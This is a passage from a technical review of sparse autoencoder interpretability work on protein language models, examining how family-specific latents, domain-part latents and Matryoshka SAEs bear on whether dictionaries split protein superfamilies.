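SAEs trained on protein language models have many latents as narrow as the merged ones in the three-subfamily example. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained TopK SAEs on several layers of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, using a million natural protein sequences. They concluded that ESM-2 represents proteins with a mix of generic and family-specific features. Generic latents respond to the same pattern in many kinds of protein. Family-specific latents respond strongly to members of one family and weakly, if at all, to other proteins.

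One of their generic latents is active on disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in proteins from many families. One of their family-specific latents is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that make bacteria resistant to penicillin and related antibiotics. It is only marginally active on similar helices in other proteins.

The beta-lactamase latent responds to one part of one kind of protein, so it is narrower than both "beta-lactamase" and "helix". Adams and colleagues also found several helix latents rather than a single general one, each with its own conditions, such as the start of a helix, a helix buried inside the protein, or a helix of a certain length.

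### What counts as family-specific

Adams and colleagues tested each latent as a classifier for one protein family. They used proteins from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt sequence database, and clustered them at 30% sequence identity so that a latent could not score well just by activating on near-copies of one protein. For each latent, they found the protein with the highest activation and looked up its InterPro family. They tried nine activation thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9 on a normalised scale, and kept the one that best separated this family from all other proteins. A latent counts as family-specific if its F1 on held-out proteins is above 0.7.

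A latent can pass this cutoff even if it represents a group somewhat narrower or broader than the family. A latent that never activates outside the family passes if it activates on more than 54% of the members. So a latent for a subfamily that makes up 60% of a family would count as specific to the whole family, with an F1 of 0.75. A latent for a broader group would also pass if the family made up 60% of that group. InterPro entries are also nested, so the result depends on which entry counts as a protein's family.

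The test is less suited to finding superfamily latents. Take the hypothetical superfamily of twelve equal families again, and suppose a dictionary has one perfect latent for all of it. The test compares this latent with only one of the twelve families. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/12, so its F1 is about 0.15 and it fails, just like the latent for disordered regions. If training replaced it with one latent per family, all twelve would pass, and the count of family-specific latents would rise from zero to twelve. The count would not show that a broader latent had been lost.

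### How the count changes with sparsity, width and layer

In layer 24, with the width held at about 8,000, Adams and colleagues found more family-specific latents at lower values of $k$, the number of latents that can be active on each residue. They suggest that family-specific latents carry the most salient signals for reconstruction, so they remain when few latents can be active. Splitting is also more frequent at a low L0, and it would increase the number of family-specific latents too. Adams and colleagues chose the TopK design for its good reconstructions, but they acknowledge that it may increase absorption.

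Wider dictionaries also had more family-specific latents. Adams and colleagues sorted activation patterns into categories such as single residues, short motifs and nearly whole sequences, and the mix stayed much the same as width changed, contrary to their expectation. The added latents responded to stretches of similar length, but more of them were specific to a family, as one would expect if they were dividing up the cases of broader latents. However, the paper reports the number of family-specific latents, not their share of the dictionary. A wider dictionary has more latents of every kind, so part of the increase may not reflect greater selectivity. This does not affect the result for $k$, where the width was constant.

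The comparison between layers used 4,096 latents and $k = 64$ throughout. The number of family-specific latents peaked in the early-to-middle layers and then declined. Latents active over long stretches were also more common in earlier layers. Adams and colleagues suggest that later layers specialise in the final prediction of amino acids, for which shorter and more specific activations may be more useful. Since the settings did not change, this pattern probably reflects ESM-2 more than the dictionary.

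Early layers also lacked some of the generic latents found later. In layer 4, the latent that contributed most to a classifier for helices detected proline, an amino acid that often appears at the ends of helices. By layer 16, the most useful latents were active almost exclusively on helices. A missing generic latent can therefore mean that the model has not computed the concept by that layer.

Adams and colleagues also tested whether family-specific latents affect ESM-2's predictions. They fixed one latent's activation at between half and four times its maximum, then ran the rest of the model on the altered reconstruction. The predicted sequence changed least at conserved positions, where most members of the family have the same amino acid. This result is an average over the 168 latents that left more than 20% of residues unchanged at the weakest setting, so it may not hold for the others.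 The result suggests that ESM-2 responds to these directions as signs of family membership. A latent that merged a family with its superfamily would probably produce the same result, since it would supply both directions at once.

### Single families and Gene Ontology terms

Other researchers have matched latents to families without choosing the families in advance. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs both on ESM-2's representations of single amino acids and on its representations of whole proteins. They used the language model Claude to describe what each latent responds to. Many latents matched specific families or functions, including NAD kinases and the IUNH and PTH hydrolase families.

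The whole-protein latents were also tightly associated with terms at all levels of the Gene Ontology, a hierarchical vocabulary for what proteins do and where they do it. Some broad concepts may therefore still have their own latents, but an association with a broad term is evidence of this only if recall is high as well as precision. A latent for NAD kinases will have high precision for "kinase activity" even if it misses nearly all other kinases.

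The choice of database also matters, because hierarchical codes let researchers test which level a latent fits best, while a flat list of families can only show which family, if any, it matches. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) compared latents with more than 20 sources of annotations, some of which use hierarchical codes.

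### The ESM C dictionary

ESM C is a more recent protein language model, and its largest version has six billion parameters. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits this version and its SAE to Candido and colleagues at EvolutionaryScale and Biohub, who released both in January 2026. The SAE reconstructs the 2,560 numbers that layer 60 computes for each residue, using exactly 64 of its 16,384 latents at a time. Its activations for 6.8 billion proteins are publicly available.

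Hu and colleagues used several copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, working together, to describe every latent and assign it to a category. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 latents) and ligand-binding sites (2,984). Domains account for another 2,254 latents and catalytic functions for 1,189. None of the categories they list corresponds to a level such as family or superfamily, so the totals don't show how many latents cover a whole superfamily and how many cover one branch of it.

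Hu and colleagues used this dictionary to predict the EC numbers of enzymes. The first digit of an EC number gives one of seven broad classes, such as hydrolases, and further digits narrow down the reaction. The benchmark had 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes, divided into 161 groups by the first three digits of their EC numbers. For each enzyme, Hu and colleagues averaged every latent's activation over the chain and listed the 64 latents with the highest averages. They then trained a linear classifier on these lists.

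The classifier assigned 78.9% of test enzymes to the correct group. A similar classifier based only on which three-residue fragments occur in a sequence reached 57.3%. BLASTp, a standard program that looks for similar sequences, reached 80.5% by copying the annotation of the best match. Adding the latents' activation strengths raised the SAE classifier's accuracy to 85.6%.

A linear classifier can add up many family-specific latents, so it could produce these results even if the dictionary does not have one latent per reaction. The random split between training and test data also favours this approach, because most test enzymes had relatives in the training data (BLASTp found a match for 87.4%). For the remaining 123 enzymes, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct group 62.1% of the time, so the latents capture something that BLASTp misses. This could be either a shared reaction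 or a distant family relationship.

### One latent for a reaction, or one for each family

Enzymes that catalyze the same kind of reaction can come from unrelated families, as trypsin and subtilisin do. A dictionary could have one latent for the reaction that is active in both families, or a separate latent for each.

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on this question by calculating the mutual information between each latent and the seven broad classes. This measures how much knowing whether a latent is active reduces uncertainty about the class, with zero meaning not at all. The table below lists the top latent they report for each of five classes, with GPT-5's descriptions shortened. The last two columns, calculated from the number of enzymes in each class, show the score a perfect latent for the class would have and the share of the class the top latent would cover if it were never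 active on other enzymes.

| Enzyme class | What the top latent responds to | Its score | Score of a perfect latent | Share of class covered if there are no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidoreductases (EC 1) | Rossmann-fold segments that bind NAD(P)H | 0.037 | 0.49 | 11% |
| Transferases (EC 2) | A phosphate-binding loop, the P-loop | 0.022 | 0.51 | 7% |
| Hydrolases (EC 3) | The catalytic triad of the α/β-hydrolase fold | 0.025 | 0.53 | 7% |
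| Ligases (EC 6) | The ATP-grasp fold | 0.055 | 0.27 | 26% |
| Translocases (EC 7) | Bundles of helices that cross a membrane | 0.066 | 0.31 | 28% |

None of these latents comes close to covering its class. Their descriptions refer to particular folds and motifs, some of which occur in several classes. The P-loop latent's description, for example, includes kinases and other nucleotide-binding proteins. The hydrolase latent is the most relevant to trypsin and subtilisin because it responds to a catalytic triad, but its description places the triad in a fold that neither enzyme has, so it should not activate on either.

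The scores are probably only a rough guide. Hu and colleagues state that ligases had the highest score, although they report a higher one for translocases. They also warn that the GPT-5 descriptions may contain errors.

Averaging over the chain could also hide a latent for a shared reaction. A latent active only on the catalytic serine of a 300-residue enzyme keeps 1/300 of its activation after averaging, while one active along a whole domain keeps most of it. Only the 64 latents with the highest averages count as active on the protein, so this analysis could miss a latent for the active sites of all serine proteases. The seven classes are also very broad. Hydrolases include every enzyme that uses water to break a bond, so a single latent for all of them would be surprising. A narrower class, such as 3.4.21, which includes both trypsin and subtilisin, would be a fairer test.

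In another experiment, Hu and colleagues removed one three-digit group at a time from the training data and tested how well the classifier predicted the broad class of the enzymes in that group. Its accuracy averaged 47.7% over the 60 largest groups, and was highest for hydrolases (68.3%) and lowest for isomerases (22.6%). The classifier based on three-residue fragments reached 26.6%. Hu and colleagues also compare their result with the 14.3% accuracy of a random guess among seven classes, which is a low baseline, since always guessing "hydrolase" would be correct for about 23% of the benchmark.

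Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the latents capture the chemistry of unfamiliar enzymes. But removing a three-digit group leaves its members' relatives in the training data. The α/β-hydrolase fold includes enzymes that cut esters and enzymes that cut peptides, which have different three-digit numbers but the same first digit. A latent for this fold could lead the classifier to the right class without representing the reaction. To show that the dictionary represents a reaction shared by unrelated families, researchers would have to remove whole superfamilies from the training data and test whether the classifier still recognises their reactions.

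### Latents in a model trained to fold

A model that also learns how proteins fold might represent active sites in a more general way, because residues that are far apart in a chain often meet in the folded protein. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained such a model in *RumiFold*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a text language model, the final-layer output of ESM C 6B for each residue of a protein, and trained it to predict the protein's structure and answer questions about it. When it answers, the model reads information that its layers stored for each residue during folding, which Lu and colleagues call the folding memory.

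They trained TopK SAEs on the folding memory and, for comparison, on the ESM C output that the model receives. The SAEs have 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, matching the ESM C dictionary released by Candido and colleagues. When they replaced the folding memory with the SAE's reconstruction, the F1 of the model's answers about protein function fell only from 0.781 to 0.774, so the latents retain most of what the model needs for these answers.

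Lu and colleagues compared the latents with annotations of 100,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, which covered 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. A latent received a label only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than the latents of an untrained dictionary did. In the final model, 13.7% of the latents had a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled latents detect a family or domain and are active on only a few residues of each member.

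About 1% of labelled latents are specific to a kind of residue. One detects histidines that bind ubiquinone, an electron carrier in respiration (F1 = 0.96). Others detect cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75), the short KMSKS motif in the enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNA (0.71), and cysteines that hold iron–sulfur clusters (0.64).

A latent can have a high F1 for a kind of residue without working across families. If most of the annotated ubiquinone-binding histidines come from one family, a latent that detects a single position in that family would score just as well as a generic one. The disulfide latent has a lower F1 but is a better candidate for a generic latent, because disulfide bonds occur in many unrelated proteins.

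The SAE trained on ESM C's output had more labelled latents, at 21.3%, and most of them were family detectors. But fewer functional sites had a latent of their own:

| SAE trained on | Latents with a label | Domains and motifs with their own latent (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM C output | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| Folding memory, before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
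| Folding memory, after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that folding adds latents for functional sites, since most of the increase was present before they trained the model on Gene Ontology terms. But the model's earlier training also included questions about functional residues and protein function, so folding may not be the only cause. The SAEs also read from different places, one from the final layer of ESM C and the others from several layers of the folding memory. An SAE on a version of the model trained only to fold would show more clearly whether folding adds these latents. Lu and colleagues did not test the effect of removing or adding individual latents. They regard their label scores as lower bounds because Swiss-Prot annotations are incomplete.

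They used a version trained only to fold to test how well the models' own activations identify functional sites. They trained small probes on the activations to find active-site residues and scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. ESM C scored 0.15 on a split that tested the probes across families, and 0.71 and 0.86 on two other splits. The fold-only model scored higher on those two, at 0.79 and 0.92, but lower across families, at 0.10. Training to fold thus made active sites easier to find only on the splits where ESM C already did well.

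ESM C's scores for finding domains, by contrast, stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 on all three splits. This contrast suggests that neither model has a direction for active sites that applies equally well to all families. However, the active-site scores also depend on how common active-site residues are in each test set, which may explain part of the difference between splits. "Active site" also covers many unrelated reactions, so a direction for one reaction could still exist.

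An experiment on protein function gives similar evidence. For each of nine functions, including ATP binding and protein kinase activity, Lu and colleagues calculated the average difference in the folding memory between proteins with and without the function. When they removed this direction from the memory of 215 proteins that have one of the functions, the model still recognised the function in 88% of them. They infer that a single direction is only one of many carriers of a function. If so, a dictionary that represents a function with many latents may describe the model correctly.

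### Why family detectors fit two explanations

The evidence on active sites and functions concerns proteins that may share no ancestor. Neither that evidence nor a large number of family detectors settles whether a model has a common direction for the families within one superfamily.

Two hypothetical models could represent the superfamily of twelve equal families differently. In the first, a member of family $i$ has the activation $s + c_i$, where $s$ is common to the whole superfamily and $c_i$ is specific to the family. In the second, it has the activation $u_i$, and the twelve vectors have nothing in common. If an SAE learns one latent per family for each model, with decoder directions along $s + c_i$ in the first and $u_i$ in the second, the reconstructions are exact in both. In both models, all twelve latents pass the F1 test that Adams and colleagues used, and the best single latent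 for the superfamily has an F1 of 0.15. The list of labelled latents is therefore the same, even though the concept is split in the first model and distributed in the second.

The trends with width and sparsity also fit both the model with a common superfamily direction and the model without one. If there is a common direction, a narrow dictionary may have only one latent for the superfamily, which a wider dictionary has room to replace with twelve. If there is none, a wider dictionary has room for the smaller families that a narrow one may leave out. A lower $k$ can also raise the number of family-specific latents in both models. This can happen through merging if there is a common direction, or through the salience that Adams and colleagues suggest if there is none.

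Comparing the decoder directions of the twelve latents might seem to help. If every $c_i$ is $b$ times as long as $s$, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between any two latents is

$$\frac{1}{1 + b^2}$$

This similarity is 0.5 when $b = 1$, so the latents would clearly look related, but it falls to about 0.015 when $b = 8$. Two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of ESM C typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so no single pair of latents would look related, even though all twelve contain the superfamily direction. Like the overlap between a merged latent and its superfamily direction, this comparison is least informative for superfamilies whose members share little. Separating the two explanations requires a test on the model's own activations, with some families held out of training.

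## One domain annotation, several latents: InterPLM and geometric labels

Holding out families only makes sense if the latents divide a superfamily by family. Many latents that match one protein label instead respond to different stretches of the same domain. These two kinds of latent are easy to confuse in InterPLM, the set of latents that Simon and Zou matched to database labels, because its scoring penalizes a latent for part of a domain far less than a latent for one subfamily.

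### Precision per residue, recall per domain

Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs, each with 10,240 latents, on each layer of the smallest ESM-2 (eight million parameters). For each layer, they kept the SAE whose best latents had the highest average F1 across the labels.

The labels came from Swiss-Prot and covered 433 concepts, including domains, binding sites, short motifs and signal peptides. Swiss-Prot also assigns whole proteins to families, but Simon and Zou left this information out of the scoring and gave it only to Claude, which wrote descriptions of the latents. The trypsin-like proteases therefore appear as the domain "Peptidase S1" and the subtilases as "Peptidase S8". The PA clan as a whole is not among the concepts matched to a latent.

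They rescaled each latent so that its highest activation in 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins was 1. They then tried five activation thresholds between 0 and 0.8 and kept the one with the best F1, using these definitions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active residues inside the label}}{\text{all active residues}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{labelled domains with at least one active residue}}{\text{all labelled domains}}$$

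InterPLM measures precision per residue but recall per domain, because latents are often much narrower than labels. Latent 7653, for example, is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It had no false positives on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, but the domain is hundreds of residues long, so its recall per residue was only 0.011. Its recall per domain was 1.0 because it was active in every domain, and using this recall raises its F1 from 0.02 to 1.

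That seems fair for finding latents with a clear biological meaning, but the correction only helps latents that are narrow along the chain. The hypothetical latents below all match a 200-residue domain and are never active outside it.

| Where the latent is active (hypothetical) | Recall per residue | F1 per residue | Recall per domain | F1 in InterPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every residue of every domain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
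| Two residues of every domain | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Every residue, in a subfamily with half the domains | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Every residue, in a subfamily with a quarter of the domains | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Two residues, in a subfamily with a quarter of the domains | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Simon and Zou count a latent as matching a concept if its F1 is above 0.5 on both the validation and test proteins. A latent that covers 1% of every domain passes easily, but one that fully covers only one in four domains fails.

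### Eighteen latents per concept

The layer with the most matches has 2,548 matching latents and at most 143 concepts, an average of at least 17.8 latents per concept. Some of the 143 concepts are duplicates, because Swiss-Prot gives each repeated copy of a domain within a chain its own number. "Fibronectin type-III 1" and "Fibronectin type-III 2" count as two concepts although they are the same kind of domain, so the average number of latents per kind of domain is probably higher.

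The scoring rules out most feature splitting as an explanation for the average of 18 latents per concept. A latent needs an F1 above 0.5 to match a concept, which requires recall above 1/3 even with perfect precision. If latents divide the domains among themselves without overlap, at most two can each cover more than a third, so at most two can match. If twelve latents each covered one of twelve equally sized subfamilies, none would match. When 18 latents match one concept, most of them must therefore be active in many of the same domains. They may respond to different parts of the domain, nearly duplicate each other, or include a broad latent alongside narrower ones.

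The InterPLM figures are weak evidence of how often a dictionary splits a domain by subfamily, because they would be high if such splitting were rare and would leave out most of it if it were common.

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) scored latents from Simon and Zou's public dictionaries by a stricter standard. They used 110 Swiss-Prot concepts and took the negative residues from the same proteins as the positive ones, so a latent couldn't score well merely by recognising the protein. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen residue inside the label ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. A latent that is active on a share $r$ of the labelled residues and nowhere else has an AUC of $0.5 + r/2$, so latent 7653, with a per-residue recall of 0.011, would score at most about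 0.51.

For the eight-million-parameter ESM-2, the best single latent for each concept had an average AUC of 0.845, compared with 0.833 for the best single entry in the model's activation vector. For the 650-million-parameter model, both averaged 0.872. These gaps are much smaller than in the InterPLM paper, where at most 46 entries in any layer matched a concept, compared with up to 2,548 latents. The two results are not fully comparable, because AUC ignores how rare a concept is, and a unit with a high AUC can still have many false positives. Still, the smaller gaps suggest that much of the latents' advantage depends on giving full credit for matching part of a domain.

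Hinjos and Urcelay also trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, on the same activations. In the smaller ESM-2, the diffusion model's best single unit beat the best latent on 104 of the 110 concepts. A probe combining up to 20 latents matched the diffusion unit on 94 of those 104. They conclude that the dictionary holds the same information but spreads it over several latents.

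Their result is evidence that some of the spread comes from the dictionary, since a different decomposition of the same activations needs only one unit. It is weaker evidence of a single direction in ESM-2, because the diffusion model's units are nonlinear. It also does not show whether the latents divide the domain by part or by subfamily. Adding a latent for either another part or another subfamily improves a probe that labels individual residues. A k-sparse probe on whole proteins would improve only with a latent for another subfamily, because a latent for one part that is active in every instance of the domain already identifies all the proteins that contain the domain.

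### What clusters of similar latents contain

Simon and Zou also grouped latents by their decoder directions and examined a few of the clusters. The three they describe in detail are quite different from each other, which suggests that latents with similar directions are not always pieces of one split concept, and that clustering alone is not enough to find splits.

One cluster contains latents for protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins. Simon and Zou took three of these latents and found the protein on which each was most active. All three latents had activations above 0.8 on all three proteins, but they were active in different parts of the kinase binding site. One responded to a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, and the others responded to separate regions near the loop.

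Another cluster contains three latents that match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. Latent 1503 is specific to these receptors, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two are active on these receptors and on other beta barrels, which lowers their F1 to 0.793 and 0.611. If their recall were perfect, these scores would mean that about 66% and 44% of their active residues lie in the receptors. At least in this cluster, the broader latents stay active on the child category even though it has its own latent. Partial absorption is still possible, because the published scores don't show whether the broader latents are weaker on the receptors.

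The three latents in the last cluster respond to glycosyltransferases, which transfer sugars, and none of them matches a Swiss-Prot concept. Latents 2244 and 9047 are active on all three top proteins, while latent 6262 is barely active on the top proteins of the other two and seems to be specific to one type of glycosyltransferase. On a single protein, the three latents are also most active in different places, so the cluster is split by both protein part and enzyme type.

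Similar decoder directions are therefore a reason to compare two latents, but they don't show how the latents are related. Two latents may both include a direction for "kinase" whether they represent different parts of a kinase or the same part of different kinases.

### Labels built from the shape of the backbone

Database labels often cover a whole domain, so they can't describe how two latents within it differ. Silberg and colleagues found latents with finer patterns than existing databases record. For six of eight latents, they identified the smaller region with the help of a language model that searched the literature. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) automated this step using the local shape of the protein.

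They trained their own SAEs on layers 2, 4 and 6 of the smallest ESM-2, again with 10,240 latents, so their latent numbers have nothing to do with InterPLM's. To build a geometric label for one latent, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took up to 500 of the proteins on which the latent is most active and looked up the structures that AlphaFold, a structure-prediction system, had predicted for them.
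2. They reduced each structure to its backbone, with one point in space per residue. Around every residue they took a window of 21 residues and described it with 44 numbers. Most of these measure how the chain bends, twists and flattens, and how many distant residues lie close by. Five give the proportions of broad types of amino acid.
3. They marked a residue as active if the latent's activation was in the top fifth of its nonzero values. Residues with weaker activations served as difficult negatives.
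4. They trained a classifier made of 80 small decision trees to predict the active residues from the 44 numbers.

The latent's geometric label is the list of weights showing how much each of the 44 numbers contributed to the classifier's predictions. Setlur and colleagues measured the classifier's performance by the area under the precision–recall curve and tested for significance by shuffling the active residues within each protein 100 times.

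In layer 4, 92.8% of latents had a significant geometric label. A label can be significant and still have a low score, because a latent is active on only about 1% of a protein's residues and a random classifier scores about 0.01. On 10,000 held-out proteins, 18.3% of the geometric labels in layer 4 scored above 0.3, and 6% scored above 0.6. Using AlphaFold's predictions could introduce circularity, but in a check on seven proteins, the scores were close to those from experimentally determined structures.

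Setlur and colleagues then looked at latents that share an InterPro annotation. They call two such latents distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their weight vectors is below 0.5. The table gives the results and those of a later test on unfamiliar proteins.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro annotations compared | 120 | 578 | 45 |
| Latents sharing an annotation that geometry distinguishes | 59.2% | 77.5% | 68.9% |
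| Latents whose geometric label also works on metagenomic proteins | 169 | 376 | 420 |
| Metagenomic families with at least one such match (of 50,000) | 2,369 | 3,875 | 8,108 |

Most latents with the same annotation thus seem to respond to different local shapes, though most of the evidence comes from layer 4. The exact percentages are harder to interpret because the cosine similarity compares which measurements the classifiers relied on, and several of the 44 measurements overlap. Curvature, for instance, is measured over narrow, medium and wide windows, so two classifiers could use different windows to detect the same bend and still count as distinguishable. Training two classifiers for the same latent on different proteins would help show how often this happens.

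The comparison is also better at detecting splits between parts of a domain than splits between subfamilies. Related subfamilies usually share a fold, so the same helix has much the same shape in each. If a dictionary had separate latents for that helix in two subfamilies, their geometric labels would probably be alike. Splits by subfamily are therefore more likely to be among the 22.5% of layer 4 latents that geometry does not distinguish. That group would also include near-duplicates and latents for different helices of similar shape.

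### Four latents on one protein

Setlur and colleagues illustrate their result with four latents from layer 4 and the protein Q15120 (its accession number in UniProt). All four latents have the same InterPro annotation, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", and each is active in its own region:

- Latent 6775 is active on the beginning and end of a stretch rich in helices at one end of the domain.
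- Latent 5508 is active on the middle of that stretch.
- Latent 9608 is active on the segments connecting it to another helix-rich stretch.
- Latent 8254 is active on this other stretch.

The latents' geometric labels have a median cosine similarity of 0.25. On proteins that the latents share, 80.6% of comparisons show no overlap in position. On this protein, the four latents cover four parts of the ATPase domain, but a researcher who knew only the annotation might report that the dictionary had split the domain four ways.

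Choosing a single protein makes this outcome almost inevitable, though. Latents for different subfamilies would not be active together on Q15120, so a picture of it could not show them. The annotation covers a wide group, as its name suggests, including both histidine kinases and relatives of HSP90, a protein that helps others fold. The four latents might be active across the whole group or only on relatives of Q15120. If they are active only on those relatives, they would divide the domain by kind of protein as well as by part, and other latents would cover the same four regions in HSP90.

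On average, 252 of the SAE's layer 4 latents are active on each residue, although ESM-2's vector for that residue has only 320 dimensions. With so many latents active, sparsity puts little pressure on the SAE to merge a parent with its child, and several latents for the same domain will often be active at once. A sparser dictionary might divide the domain differently.

The metagenomic test better shows how far a latent extends beyond one family. Metagenomic proteins are known only from DNA collected in bulk from environments such as soil or seawater, and many resemble nothing in the annotated databases. Setlur and colleagues tested 50,000 families of these proteins and found that 77.8% of the latents in layer 4 were active on some of them. They then applied the classifiers they had trained on Swiss-Prot without retraining them, and for 376 latents the median score on these proteins was above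 0.5. Latent 8518, for example, is active on pairs of twisted, strand-rich regions in Swiss-Prot proteins. Its classifier scored 0.73 on the six metagenomic families where the latent was active, slightly higher than its 0.62 on Swiss-Prot.

Such a latent probably responds to a local shape that recurs in many families, so it is closer to the generic latents that Adams and colleagues describe than to their family-specific ones. If its best InterPro match is a particular domain, the match is misleading, and the latent shouldn't count as a piece of that domain's category. But the 376 latents make up under 4% of the dictionary. The low number may partly reflect poorer predicted structures, since AlphaFold is less confident about metagenomic proteins. The number also depends on the method, since Silberg and colleagues had earlier found 615 latents with consistent structures in metagenomic proteins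 by aligning the regions around the active residues.

### Telling parts from kinds by co-activation

Researchers can compare two latents with the same domain annotation by counting the proteins in which both are active, because latents for different parts of a domain are active in the same protein and latents for different kinds of the domain are not. Simon and Zou did this on a small scale with their three kinase latents.

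The check needs a large set of domains with the annotation, preferably with near-copies removed so that one well-studied family doesn't dominate. It should count each copy of a domain separately, since a chain may contain two copies from different subfamilies. If latent A is active in $n_A$ domains, latent B in $n_B$, and both in $n_{AB}$, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{n_{AB}}{\min(n_A, n_B)}$$

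An overlap near 1 means that the rarer latent is almost always accompanied by the other, and an overlap near 0 means that the two avoid each other. For the domains they share, the researcher also counts how often at least one residue activates both. The counts in this table are invented, for an annotation with 1,000 domains:

| How the latents are related (invented counts) | Domains with A | Domains with B | Domains with both | Overlap | Shared domains with a residue in common |
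|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts of every domain | 900 | 880 | 860 | 0.98 | 17 |
| The same part in two subfamilies | 300 | 250 | 4 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Whole superfamily, and one subfamily | 950 | 200 | 195 | 0.98 | 185 |
| Superfamily latent with a gap, and the subfamily that fills it | 800 | 200 | 6 | 0.03 | 5 |
| One part of every domain, and another part in one subfamily | 900 | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 2 |

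The kinase latents resemble the first row, and the receptor latents resemble the third. Neither pattern indicates that the dictionary has split a superfamily. For the four latents on Q15120, the published figures cover only the last column. To complete the check, Setlur and colleagues would need to report how many of the proteins that activate one latent also activate the others.

A high overlap is uninformative when both latents are common. If A is active in 900 of 1,000 domains and B is unrelated to it, the expected overlap is already 0.9. A low overlap is more informative, but it occurs both when two latents cover separate subfamilies and when a superfamily latent has a gap. Subfamily labels distinguish the two cases. In the second row, A is active in only one subfamily, while in the fourth it is active in all but one, which is the pattern of absorption.

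Overlap can also be low because A responds to a helix in one subfamily and B to a loop in another. These latents differ in both part and kind and are not pieces of the same broad latent. An alignment of the domains, such as the ones Pfam curators make, shows which residues correspond across proteins. If A and B are active at corresponding positions in different subfamilies, the case for a split by kind is much stronger.

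Dividing a domain by part could also be splitting in one sense. An SAE processes one residue at a time, so a dictionary might replace a latent for "any residue in a kinase domain" with several latents for particular regions. This would split a category of residues but not the category of kinases, because each new latent could still be active in every kinase and identify the whole family on its own.

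The result can depend on the activation threshold. In the fourth row, the superfamily latent might stay weakly active on the subfamily with the gap, as in partial absorption. The overlap would then be close to 1 at a threshold of zero, so the pair would look like the third row, but at a threshold of half the latent's maximum activation it would look like the fourth. A researcher should therefore repeat the count at several thresholds and treat a sharp drop in overlap as the threshold rises as a reason to measure how much of the parent's direction each latent supplies.

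## Matryoshka dictionaries on ESM2-3B

Counting overlaps can reveal a gap in a superfamily latent after training. Another approach is to change the training so that the gap no longer lowers the loss. Noa Nabeshima and, separately, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published a method for this in December 2024, the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues followed a few months later with a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the method is used in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. *VFUSE* (2026) applies it to a protein-design model.

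### One reconstruction loss per prefix

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but its latents have a fixed order. A prefix consists of the first $m$ latents in that order, and the latents that each prefix adds to the one before it form a group. In the version for large models, a training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all the latent activations, and the BatchTopK rule keeps the largest ones across the batch.
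2. The decoder reconstructs each input using only the active latents in the first prefix. The squared error of this reconstruction is the first loss.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next group, which gives a reconstruction from the second prefix and a second loss. It continues in this way until it has used the whole dictionary.
4. The optimiser adjusts all the weights to reduce the sum of these losses.

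If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the special case with a single prefix, the whole dictionary.

A latent in the first group contributes to every reconstruction, while one in the last group contributes only to the final one. Training therefore favours early latents that are useful on many inputs. One of Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs had 36,864 latents, and about 22 of the 32 active on an average input were among the first 2,304.

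### Why a gap in an early latent raises the loss

In the earlier example of a superfamily with three subfamilies, a member of subfamily $i$ has the activation $s + c_i$. Suppose the first prefix contains the superfamily latent, which points along $s$, and the subfamily latents come later. For a member of the smallest subfamily, the first prefix reconstructs $s$ but not $c_3$, so its squared error is 1. The later latent for that subfamily adds $c_3$, so the whole dictionary has no error.

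Now suppose the dictionary has a gap: the superfamily latent doesn't fire on this subfamily because a later, merged latent represents $s + c_3$. The whole dictionary still reconstructs the member exactly, so the gap doesn't increase the loss in ordinary training. But the first prefix doesn't include the merged latent, so it now supplies neither $s$ nor $c_3$ and has an error of 2 instead of 1. Every prefix that contains the superfamily latent but not the merged one has the same extra error of 1. With five prefixes and the merged latent in the last group, the gap adds 4 to the loss on each of these members.

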